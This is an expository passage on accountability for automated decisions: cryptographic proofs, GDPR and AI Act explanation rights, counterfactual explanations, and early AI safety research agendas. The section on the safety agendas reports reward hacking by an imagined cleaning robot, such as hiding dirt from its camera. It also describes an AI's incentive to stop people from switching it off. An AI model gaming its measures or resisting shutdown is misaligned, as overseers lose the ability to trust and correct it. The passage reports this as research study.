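A Merkle tree, which Felten had suggested for the airport's secret list, would also let visa applicants check that the list includes them. The department hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains, which it publishes. For a million entries this takes 20 rounds, so an applicant needs about 20 short strings to confirm that her entry was used to compute the published string. But she cannot tell whether the other entries belong to real people. Kroll and colleagues suggested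 methods from voting systems for dealing with this problem, but conceded that these are technically difficult.

Other abuses happen outside the software, and proving that the draw was fair would not prevent them. In 2007 Congress's auditors at the GAO found that some applicants without computers relied on agents to enter the lottery for them. Agents in Bangladesh had intercepted winners' documents and demanded up to $20,000 for their return, or forced people into sham marriages.

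The tools also have to be built into a system from the beginning. An agency cannot produce commitments for decisions it has already made, and a program that takes random numbers from its environment has to be rewritten before anyone can replay it. Kroll and colleagues accepted that the methods could be inefficient for some uses, and thought policymakers should weigh that inefficiency against the accountability they wanted.

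Kroll and colleagues' most important concession is that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. CompuCredit's model penalised customers for paying for marriage counselling, and it could have passed with a proof that it penalised all of them equally. In principle an agency can prove any property that a second program can check, but somebody must first define the property exactly. Kroll observed in the abstract of a talk at Microsoft that laws are often ambiguous because legislators could not have agreed on precise wording. He and his colleagues therefore designed the proofs to preserve evidence for a later dispute, and left judges to decide what the law means.

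### False accusations and secret laws

Kroll had worked out the protocol in his 2015 doctoral thesis at Princeton. Its security analysis was informal and considered only a dishonest agency. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes reported in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* that a dishonest member of the public could falsely accuse the agency. For example, a taxpayer could declare an income of $50,000, be chosen for an audit and then claim she had declared $40,000. Under the original design, an outsider could not reliably tell which side was lying.

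In one of two repairs, the taxpayer seals her own figures in a commitment and signs it, and both sides sign their messages. A computer took about two hours to prove that this version correctly identifies who cheated, and about half an hour to prove it for the alternative. Even with these repairs, an agency can stall by never finishing the procedure, and if its published records are unusable, the person judging the dispute needs an independent way to find out whether the decision was right. Künnemann and colleagues also left random number generation out of their model, so their result does not cover a lottery.

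The cryptography behind these proofs can also fail. A standard shortcut replaces the examiner's challenges with a hash function, and *How to prove false statements?*, a series on a cryptography blog, describes how Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked it. They showed that a proof scheme that appears secure in one setting may not be secure in another. Their attack relies on a specially constructed program, which is a problem for government use because the agency would normally write the program whose output it has to prove.

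In *Trust But Verify* (2017), Kroll and the law professor Deven Desai considered what the law should require. They drew on a theorem from the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. For similar reasons, no general test can tell whether any given program complies with a law. Programmers can still write a particular program so that others can check it, as with the toy lottery, which supports designing accountability in from the start. For private companies, Desai and Kroll also proposed whistleblower protection and public-interest lawsuits. An employee who knows that her firm built its software to cheat can report it even if the firm never agreed to prove compliance.

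Whether the public should accept proof in place of disclosure is partly a political question. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to court-approved surveillance in the United States. Judges, police and companies would commit to each secret order, prove that they had acted consistently with it, and jointly compute totals for the public. This secrecy is temporary and protects an investigation. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further, proposing public audits of secret records under rules that may themselves be secret. Such an audit could show that officials obeyed the rules, but outsiders could not object to the rules themselves. Citron objected that programmers had made policy in Colorado without public comment, and a proof that they had applied it to everyone would not have answered her objection.

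### Proofs about machine learning

A learned model is easy to commit to because its weights are just a file, but proving what it did with an input takes much more computation. In 2014 cryptographers were testing a general-purpose proof system on programs of up to 10,000 instructions, roughly the number of multiplications that Burrell's digit recogniser needs to read one digit.

Since then, researchers have designed proofs specifically for neural networks. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and kept the weights secret. An ordinary graphics processor computes such a pass in about a second. The following year, *zkGPT* reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to less than 25 seconds. One purpose of such proofs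 is to stop a company that charges for a large model from quietly answering with a cheaper one. This is procedural regularity again, since the customer learns that the promised model produced the answer but not whether the answer is right.

Training is harder to prove because it repeats the calculation thousands of times. Kaizen (2024), a system for proving training, took about 15 minutes to prove a single step on 16 images for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove. Training is easier to prove for simpler models. Researchers who had done so for logistic regression, a common method for credit scoring, wrote in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they wanted an alternative to ordinary audits because companies are unwilling to give auditors free access to their models and data. They added that the auditors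 are usually businesses paid by the companies they audit.

A proof of training would show that a model came from a particular set of data, but not that the data were any good. Idaho's officials could have proved that their disability budgets followed from 733 records, and the proof would have been valid even if the records were full of mistakes.

Proofs of fairness have a similar weakness. *FairProof* (2024) can certify that a very small neural network treats one person the same as similar people who differ in a trait such as sex, without revealing the network's weights. This goes further than an outside audit, which can only sample such comparisons. But someone has to define who counts as similar, and if the company does, it can choose a definition that its model satisfies.

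### Public dice in Colorado, and no visa lottery

Zero-knowledge proofs for government decisions are still mostly proposals and prototypes. Public bodies have adopted the simpler tools first. Since 2017 Colorado has audited its elections by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records. Counties first submit their electronic records with a hash of each file, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. State officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit seed. Published software uses the seed to choose the ballots, so anyone can repeat the selection. This step needs no zero-knowledge proof because the rule and the seed can both be public.

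The visa lottery would need proof without disclosure to protect its entrants' privacy, but there has been no new draw to verify in 2026. By early September the State Department had suspended all diversity visas while it reviewed its screening, according to the Hindustan Times' *US halts diversity immigrant visa issuance worldwide* (2026). It had also failed to open registration for the 2027 lottery. A law firm that represents lottery winners sued, and on October 14 a federal court ordered the department to start accepting entries by November 1.

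An appeals court suspended that order on October 29. The judges wrote that the department had given no explanation and was "effectively canceling" the programme, but they thought the statute probably did not protect the law firm's interests (Rahman, 2026, in *Green Card Update*). Rahman reported that three days later Ivan Ivannikov, a Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who intends to enter the lottery himself, filed a new suit to make the department open registration.

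## Europe's data protection law and the right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions, a different approach from the cryptographic proofs of Kroll and colleagues. It binds private companies as well as public bodies. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Scholars soon disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court did not settle the main point until 2025.

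### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies directly in every member state, without national legislation, and it also covers foreign companies that process the data of people in the EU. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Three parts of it matter here:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision.
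- Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks for access.
- Recital 71 lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding.

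The word "solely" limits these protections to fully automated decisions. They plainly cover a lender whose software turns down online applications. In Colorado's welfare system, caseworkers finalised the computer's recommendations, so a European agency with the same arrangement could argue that a person had made the decision. That argument would be weak if the caseworkers approved almost every recommendation.

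### The dispute over the text

Two months after the GDPR's adoption, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, wrote that the regulation would "effectively create" such a right. They relied on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions, read together with the safeguards in Article 22. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could ask whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. They expected such explanations to be hardest to give for neural networks.

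They also described a kind of discrimination that such questions might uncover. Suppose a lender has records of 500 borrowers, 450 white and 50 non-white, and 95% of each group repaid. The lender is cautious and approves a group only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its repayment rate is above 90%. That lower end is about 93% for white borrowers but 89% for non-white borrowers, because the lender has fewer records of them. It therefore refuses every non-white applicant, although the two groups are equally reliable.

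The main reply came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations by subject and by timing:

| Subject of the explanation | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Possible: "We consider income and missed payments" | Possible |
| Why it reached one decision | Impossible, because there is no decision yet | Possible: "Your missed payments cost you 15 points" |

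People who spoke of a right to explanation usually meant an explanation of a particular decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues could not find this right in the binding text. Article 22 lists three safeguards, none of which is an explanation. An earlier draft had included one, and legislators seemed to have left it out on purpose. Organisations must usually comply with Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, before any decision exists, so at that point they can only explain the system. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but it uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", a phrase that suggests a decision still to come. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed".

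Later that year, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 provide a right to explanation, whether or not anyone uses that phrase. They thought courts should interpret "meaningful" by what the information is for. At a minimum, it must enable people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law, including the right to contest an automated decision.

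The discarded draft is good evidence for the narrow reading, but the legislators kept the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know why it was made. The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision also depends on how much detail the organisation gives. If a lender discloses that it subtracts 7.5 points for each missed payment, an applicant who has a copy of her data can work out her own result, but she can't if the lender discloses only that it considers missed payments.

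### Doubts about the remedy

From 2017, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who work on technology law, doubted that explanations were the right remedy, whatever the law's text meant. They thought the law was unclear about when anyone could claim an explanation, and that the tools computer scientists were building might not produce the kind of explanation lawyers had in mind. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that individual privacy rights had historically put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, and warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people have an apparent remedy that does little for them in practice.

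The case of Idaho's disability budgets supports this concern, since finding out what was wrong with the formula took a lawsuit and about $50,000 of analysis, even though the formula had already been disclosed. An explanation of one decision also seldom reveals that a system treats a whole group worse than others.

Edwards and Veale wanted the debate to move towards a "right to better decisions". The GDPR already contains one duty of this kind. An organisation must assess the risks before it begins extensive automated evaluation of people that significantly affects them, whether or not anyone has complained. But an organisation that assesses its own system has reasons to be lenient, and an individual's right to ask questions provides at least some outside check. Edwards and Veale also discussed French administrative law, which requires public agencies to explain individual decisions that used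 an algorithm, even if an official made the final choice.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, joined Russell in proposing an explanation that companies could give anyway. They wanted people to receive it after any automated decision, favourable or unfavourable, even if a human was involved or the effects were minor.

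A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data, ideally the smallest one, that would have produced a different result. "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (2017) gives the example of a lender that, without showing an applicant its formula, tells her that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

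A computer can find the change by searching for new data, x′, that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f is the model, y′ is the result she wants, and d measures how far the new data are from the real data. The first term penalises missing y′, and the second penalises large changes to the data. The search raises λ, which increases the first penalty, until the model's output is as close to y′ as required. Training a model uses a similar search, but it adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed.

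Incomes and missed payments have different units, so Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that fact:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁|/MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂|/MAD₂ + …

The MAD for income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. A change of £10,000 counts for less where incomes vary widely.

Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds minus 7.5 points for each missed payment, and it approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed two payments scores 15. The MAD is £10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. If λ is 0.01, the best solution is an income of £40,000, which would score only 25. The best income rises to £44,500 when λ is 0.1 and £44,950 when λ is 1, and it approaches £45,000 as λ increases further.

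Other changes would also get her the loan:

| Income | Missed payments | Score | Distance | Distance with each term squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | 2 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| £30,000 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| £37,500 | 1 | 30 | 1.75 | 1.56 |

Which change is "smallest" depends on how someone chooses to measure it. The formula for d makes the first row the closest. Squaring the terms would favour the third row, because it makes one large change count for more than two moderate ones. Wachter and colleagues preferred the unsquared version because it tends to change only a few facts, which makes the explanation easier to follow. If the MAD for income were £5,000, the first row's distance would be 3, and the closest change would be having no missed payments.

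A poor distance measure can give absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average prediction. With an unscaled, squared distance, one answer changed a student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6.

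A counterfactual, unlike a LIME explanation, comes from the model itself, so the lender can check that it is true. It resembles the credit-score simulator that Citron and Pasquale proposed, except that the company chooses which change to show and so reveals less of the formula.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

Suppose both missed payments are mistakes in the applicant's file. Without them she would have scored 30 and received the loan. The lender tells her only that she needed to earn £45,000, which is true but gives her no reason to look for the mistakes. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several different counterfactuals, and here the second row of the table would have alerted her to the mistakes. They also hoped that counterfactuals would help people check their data for errors, but this works only if the explanation mentions the wrong entry.

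The law school experiment shows a similar gap. Under the preferred distance measure, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white as well as their exam scores. Those for the three white students changed only the exam scores, although the same network had assessed everyone. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the prediction, but leaving race unchanged is not evidence that it had no effect. Wachter and colleagues accepted this and thought large-scale statistics were better for finding systematic bias.

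The method also changes some facts while keeping the others fixed, which may not be possible in practice. Suppose the lender adds one point for each year in the current job, and the applicant has been in hers for five years. She now scores 20, and an income of £40,000 would raise her score to 30. But if she has to change jobs to earn that much, she loses the five points, scores 25 and is still refused. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public. That choice is reasonable for explaining a past decision, but it makes the explanation less reliable as advice.

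A counterfactual, like a cryptographic proof, doesn't show whether a lender should have considered a fact, such as the payments for therapy that CompuCredit used.

### Which company has made the decision

A person who wants an explanation has to know who owes it to her. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a bank a poor score for an applicant who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If that were correct, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

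In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored, according to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The Court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition with exceptions, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

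The ruling covers the kind of private vendor that American due process law does not, such as the company behind Houston's teacher scores. But the Court did not say how strongly a company must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. If a manager treats the score as one consideration among many, the person affected may still have no claim under it.

### The €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

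The facts in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) show why the customer might have doubted the company's explanation. The company had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the operator had refused her a contract with a €10 bill. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The company gave her no further information, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had already done enough.

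She sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought that she should receive:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

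The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result in their case. This largely settled the 2017 dispute. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The difference between explaining a system and explaining one decision no longer limits the right.

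The Court did not require everything on the expert's list. It held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the system is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

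This makes the explanation easier to understand but harder to verify. CK's main problem was that the information she received did not match what had happened to her. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the score it had sent her and the real assessment, but a short, plain explanation can also be wrong. The expert's list of other people's scores would have given her an independent check, though it would have somewhat reduced those people's privacy.

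The Court held that a company that withholds information because it contains a trade secret or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Wexler had proposed a similar compromise for American criminal trials, but hers would let the defence examine the secret, while in Europe the person may have to rely on an official's examination.

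According to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court still had to decide the dispute itself. By then, more than five years had passed since CK won her first case. Few people would spend that long on a €10 phone contract, and Edwards and Veale had warned about a burden much like this. However, the ruling binds courts throughout the EU, so later applicants can use it without repeating her lawsuit.

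### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

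Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of the gap left by the word "solely" in the GDPR. A manager who reads an AI system's rating of an employee and then personally decides to dismiss her has not made a solely automated decision, but Article 86 can still apply. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may know little about how the vendor built it, though the Act separately requires vendors to give users instructions and information.

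In other ways Article 86 is narrower. It covers only listed uses, allows exceptions in EU and national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also excludes software that is not AI. Under the Act's preamble, systems that only carry out rules written by people are not AI, so Article 86 probably would not cover a program like Colorado's.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed postponing the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so it was unclear whether anyone could use the right in the meantime. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the amending regulation on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy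 Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

At the same time, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendments would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. A company could also treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would give lenders more legal certainty. Applicants could no longer argue that a human should have decided from the start, though they could still contest the result.

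The change met resistance early. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed a first Council draft that appeared to have removed the change. In June, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft that largely kept the protections on automated decisions from an earlier draft on civil liberties, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

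The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The definition matters for explanations because Article 15 gives people rights only over personal data. A company that could show its data no longer counted as personal would not have to explain how it used them.

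*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Negotiations can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, and Rudl reported that this was expected in February 2027. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 therefore remains in force, along with the right to an explanation that the Court recognised in CK's case.

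## What the AI safety agendas of 2015 and 2016 said about opacity and control

While lawyers argued about how people could challenge a score, some AI researchers worried about systems that pursue something other than what their designers intended. Two documents set out much of the early programme for preventing this, which became known as alignment research. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, recommends research topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five technical problems in more detail. Like the accountability scholars, both groups of researchers wanted people to be able to correct complicated software, but they wrote very little about the people whom software scores.

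### The research priorities of 2015

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. People at a 2015 conference on the future of AI contributed to the draft, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the research. Under law and ethics, the authors listed five topics:

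- **Autonomous vehicles.** If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits and no thanks. What liability rules would still let the public benefit?
- **Machine ethics.** How should a vehicle weigh a small chance of injuring someone against almost certain and expensive damage?
- **Autonomous weapons.** Can they comply with humanitarian law, and could governments define and enforce a ban?
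- **Privacy.** How should the right to privacy apply to AI systems that interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails?
- **Professional ethics.** What part should computer scientists play in the law and ethics of AI?

Nothing here concerns due process, discrimination by scoring systems, or secrecy that keeps people from challenging a decision. The word "transparency" appears only under autonomous weapons. Russell and colleagues came closest to discussing scoring in their section on the economy, where they named finance and insurance among the markets that AI might disrupt by predicting how people behave. Credit bureaus had been selling such predictions for decades. The section covers the effect on markets but does not discuss the borrower who gets a wrong prediction.

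They mentioned race, class and gender only once, when they warned that automating jobs could make incomes more unequal and that the disparity might fall disproportionately along those lines. That concern is about who gains from AI across the whole economy. Sweeney's study of arrest ads and ProPublica's analysis of error rates examined how a single system treated different groups, a separate question that needs different evidence. The authors said their examples were not exhaustive, so an omission does not mean they thought a subject unimportant.

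### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues sorted the technical work by the ways a system can fail:

- **Verification:** did the engineers build the system right? They try to prove that it has certain formal properties.
- **Validity:** did they build the right system? One that meets its formal requirements may still do harm.
- **Security:** can outsiders deliberately manipulate it?
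- **Control:** if the engineers got it wrong, can people still fix it once it is running?

Colorado's benefits software illustrates the difference between verification and validity. Even if engineers had proved that its rules engine applied every entry in the decision tables exactly, the proof would not have helped the women who lost Medicaid under limits that were not in any law, because the mistake was in the tables.

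The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again. A proof about such a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose φ is that the floor is flat, and ψ is that the robot collects at least 100 grams of dirt an hour. On a staircase φ is false, so the proof guarantees nothing. On a flat floor the robot can satisfy ψ by dumping and collecting the same 100 grams every hour. A requirement about the cleanliness of the floor would be better, but nobody can prove it is the right one, because desirable behaviour has no formal definition to check it against.

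Engineers know how the computer that runs an ordinary program will behave, but they know a robot's surroundings only in part, which makes the robot harder to verify. Learning makes verification harder still. Statistical theory offers some guarantees about what a program will learn, but they mostly apply under unrealistic conditions and become useful only with impractically large amounts of data.

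On control, the agenda covers when a vehicle should hand over to its driver, and how to save human judgement for the decisions where it is most valuable. Its long-term part deals with the possibility that the system itself may be an obstacle to human control. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not finish the task afterwards. A system without this tendency is called corrigible.

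### Scalable oversight and the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016, a month after ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They thought discussion of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and preferred problems that researchers could study in existing systems. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

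"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated all five of its problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. For example, the robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Methods it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

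Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a cleaning robot when a proper check takes too much time or effort to do often. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but set aside a mobile phone that may be lost. It can ask people whether they have lost anything, but not every time it picks something up. The designers might want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. They can't arrange that for every training example, so they rely on signals that are easier to get, such as whether any dirt is visible.

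Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times in training and a full inspection takes three hours. Inspecting every result would take 3,000 hours, while inspecting 50 would take 150. A camera can check all 1,000 for visible dirt. It detects none in 40 of the 50 inspected results, and the inspectors are satisfied with 36 of those, so a clear floor predicts a satisfactory inspection 90% of the time. But if the robot's reward depends only on the camera, it may learn to sweep dirt under the rug. The camera will then show a clear floor every time, and the 90% figure will no longer hold.

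Amodei and colleagues proposed a form of training in which the robot sees its true reward for only a few of its attempts, while the designers judge it on all of them. The robot has to learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward and when they stop doing so. Sweeping dirt under the rug would then be a poor strategy, because it would spoil a signal without improving the true reward. In one version, the robot chooses when to ask for an inspection. As a first experiment, they suggested showing a program its reward on a random 10% of its attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, to see whether it learned almost as quickly as it would if it saw every reward.

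They also suggested a hierarchy in which people reward a top-level agent, which sets tasks and rewards for the agents below it. They conceded that the lower agents might not serve the top agent's real goals, which would repeat the original problem one level down.

### Accidents that had already happened

Some of these problems already existed in scoring systems. The Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that nobody had validated COMPAS for the state. That left a risk of distributional shift, in which a model may predict badly, with no visible sign of error, because the people it scores differ from those in its data.

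*Concrete Problems* uses online advertising as an example of a feedback loop. If software displays popular ads in larger type, more people click on them, and an ad that is briefly popular can become permanently dominant. According to the paper, a company could catch an obvious case in testing, or replace the system later and lose only some revenue. The arrest ads in Sweeney's study may also have resulted from clicks, but they harmed the people named whether or not anyone lost revenue.

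Amodei and colleagues also wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people typically have limited potential for harm. This is reasonable for their example, speech recognition, but it fits the Colorado case badly. The software there only recommended decisions, and the caseworkers who finalised them still failed to stop a great many errors.

### Fairness and transparency in the closing list

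Near its end, the paper lists related problems that it does not cover: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each has a one-sentence question and a few references. The fairness question is how to make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate, and the transparency question is how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. The paper describes research on these problems as urgent and likely to overlap usefully with its own.

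The six works cited under fairness are mostly computer science. In *Fairness through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues required a system to treat similar people similarly. If D is the difference between two people's chances of a given outcome and d measures how much they differ for the purpose of the decision, then

D ≤ d

If two loan applicants differ by 0.05 on this measure and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other must have at least a 75% chance. The hard part is choosing d, which may require the system to have information about race or culture. Kroll and colleagues, who cited the same paper, gave the example of a social network that treats unusual names as a sign of a fake profile. It will wrongly flag real people from cultures that value unique names unless it accounts for the culture a name comes from.

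Another paper that both groups cited, *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) by Richard Zemel and colleagues, describes a method that replaces each person's data with one of a set of prototypes. Members of a protected group are as likely as anyone else to be assigned any given prototype, so a lender who sees only a person's prototype cannot infer whether that person belongs to the group.

The paper's reference closest to the legal scholarship is *Hiring by Algorithm* (2016), on disparate impact, by the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa and colleagues. The paper does not cite *The Scored Society*, *The Black Box Society* or Burrell's article on opacity. The four works it cites under transparency are about visualising neural networks, not trade secrets or a person's right to notice.

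### Sources that both sides used

The two literatures nevertheless shared several sources. On vehicle liability, Russell and colleagues cited *Machines Without Principals*, by the law professor David Vladeck, which appeared in the same issue of the *Washington Law Review* as *The Scored Society*, according to the contents list at vLex (2019), a legal database. Citron and Pasquale wrote *The Scored Society* for a symposium on artificial intelligence and thanked Ryan Calo, later Citron's co-author, among others, for including them. Russell and colleagues also thanked Calo, for feedback on the research priorities, and cited his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission.

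Both texts cite *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report on autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic. Russell and colleagues cited it for the idea of a ban. Citron and Pasquale took from it a distinction between three kinds of weapon:

- Human in the loop: the weapon uses force only on a person's command.
- Human on the loop: it acts by itself, but a person can override it.
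- Human out of the loop: it acts without any human involvement.

They used this to argue that a person should be able to review a stigmatising score. They admitted that far more is at stake in war than in a worse interest rate, but thought the analogy worth keeping as predictions came to affect more of people's lives.

Kroll and colleagues cited the verified operating system core seL4, as did Russell and colleagues in their research priorities. Both groups also mentioned Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely used internet software. Russell and colleagues treated it as the kind of fault that verified systems could make rarer. Kroll and colleagues used it to argue against relying on disclosure, because the mistake went unnoticed for two years even though anyone could have read the code.

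Russell and colleagues, like Kroll and colleagues, warned that proving software meets its specification does not make the specification right. Both groups saw the same difficulty in writing the law into software. Russell and colleagues wrote that a literal translation of a body of law would work badly, because those who write laws expect people to apply them flexibly, case by case. They suggested that machines might infer people's values from their behaviour. Kroll and colleagues preferred to design systems that courts could review afterwards. The accountability literature had already described a weakness in inferring values from behaviour. A program that treats an employer's past hiring choices as evidence of good values may learn to discriminate.

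All three technical papers invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Kroll and colleagues apply it to people who change their behaviour to get a better score. *Concrete Problems* describes a robot that is rewarded for using cleaning supplies and games the measure by pouring bleach down the drain. Both papers consider secrecy as a defence. A designer might prevent the robot from learning how its reward is calculated. A tax authority might hide the signs of evasion it looks for from taxpayers, but unlike secrecy towards a robot, this can deprive people of a chance to object.

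They also differed over random experiments. If misleading data lead a hiring program to predict wrongly that women will perform badly, it will hire mostly men and so collect little evidence of its error. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggested that it sometimes hire people it predicts will do badly and record how they perform. Amodei and colleagues worried that random actions could cause damage nobody could undo. Both points apply to lending, where a few experimental loans could correct a biased model but could also leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay.

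### Four words with different meanings

| Word | In the accountability scholarship | In the safety agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | An organisation hides how it decides, or the people affected cannot understand it | Even the designers may not know what a trained system has learned |
| Transparency | Information for the people scored, courts, regulators and the public | Mainly, tools that help researchers understand a model |
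| Oversight | Courts, agencies or outside experts review decisions and the rules behind them | Designers or users judge a system's behaviour, often during training |
| Control | Legal power over the organisation that runs the system | The ability to correct, redirect or switch off the system |

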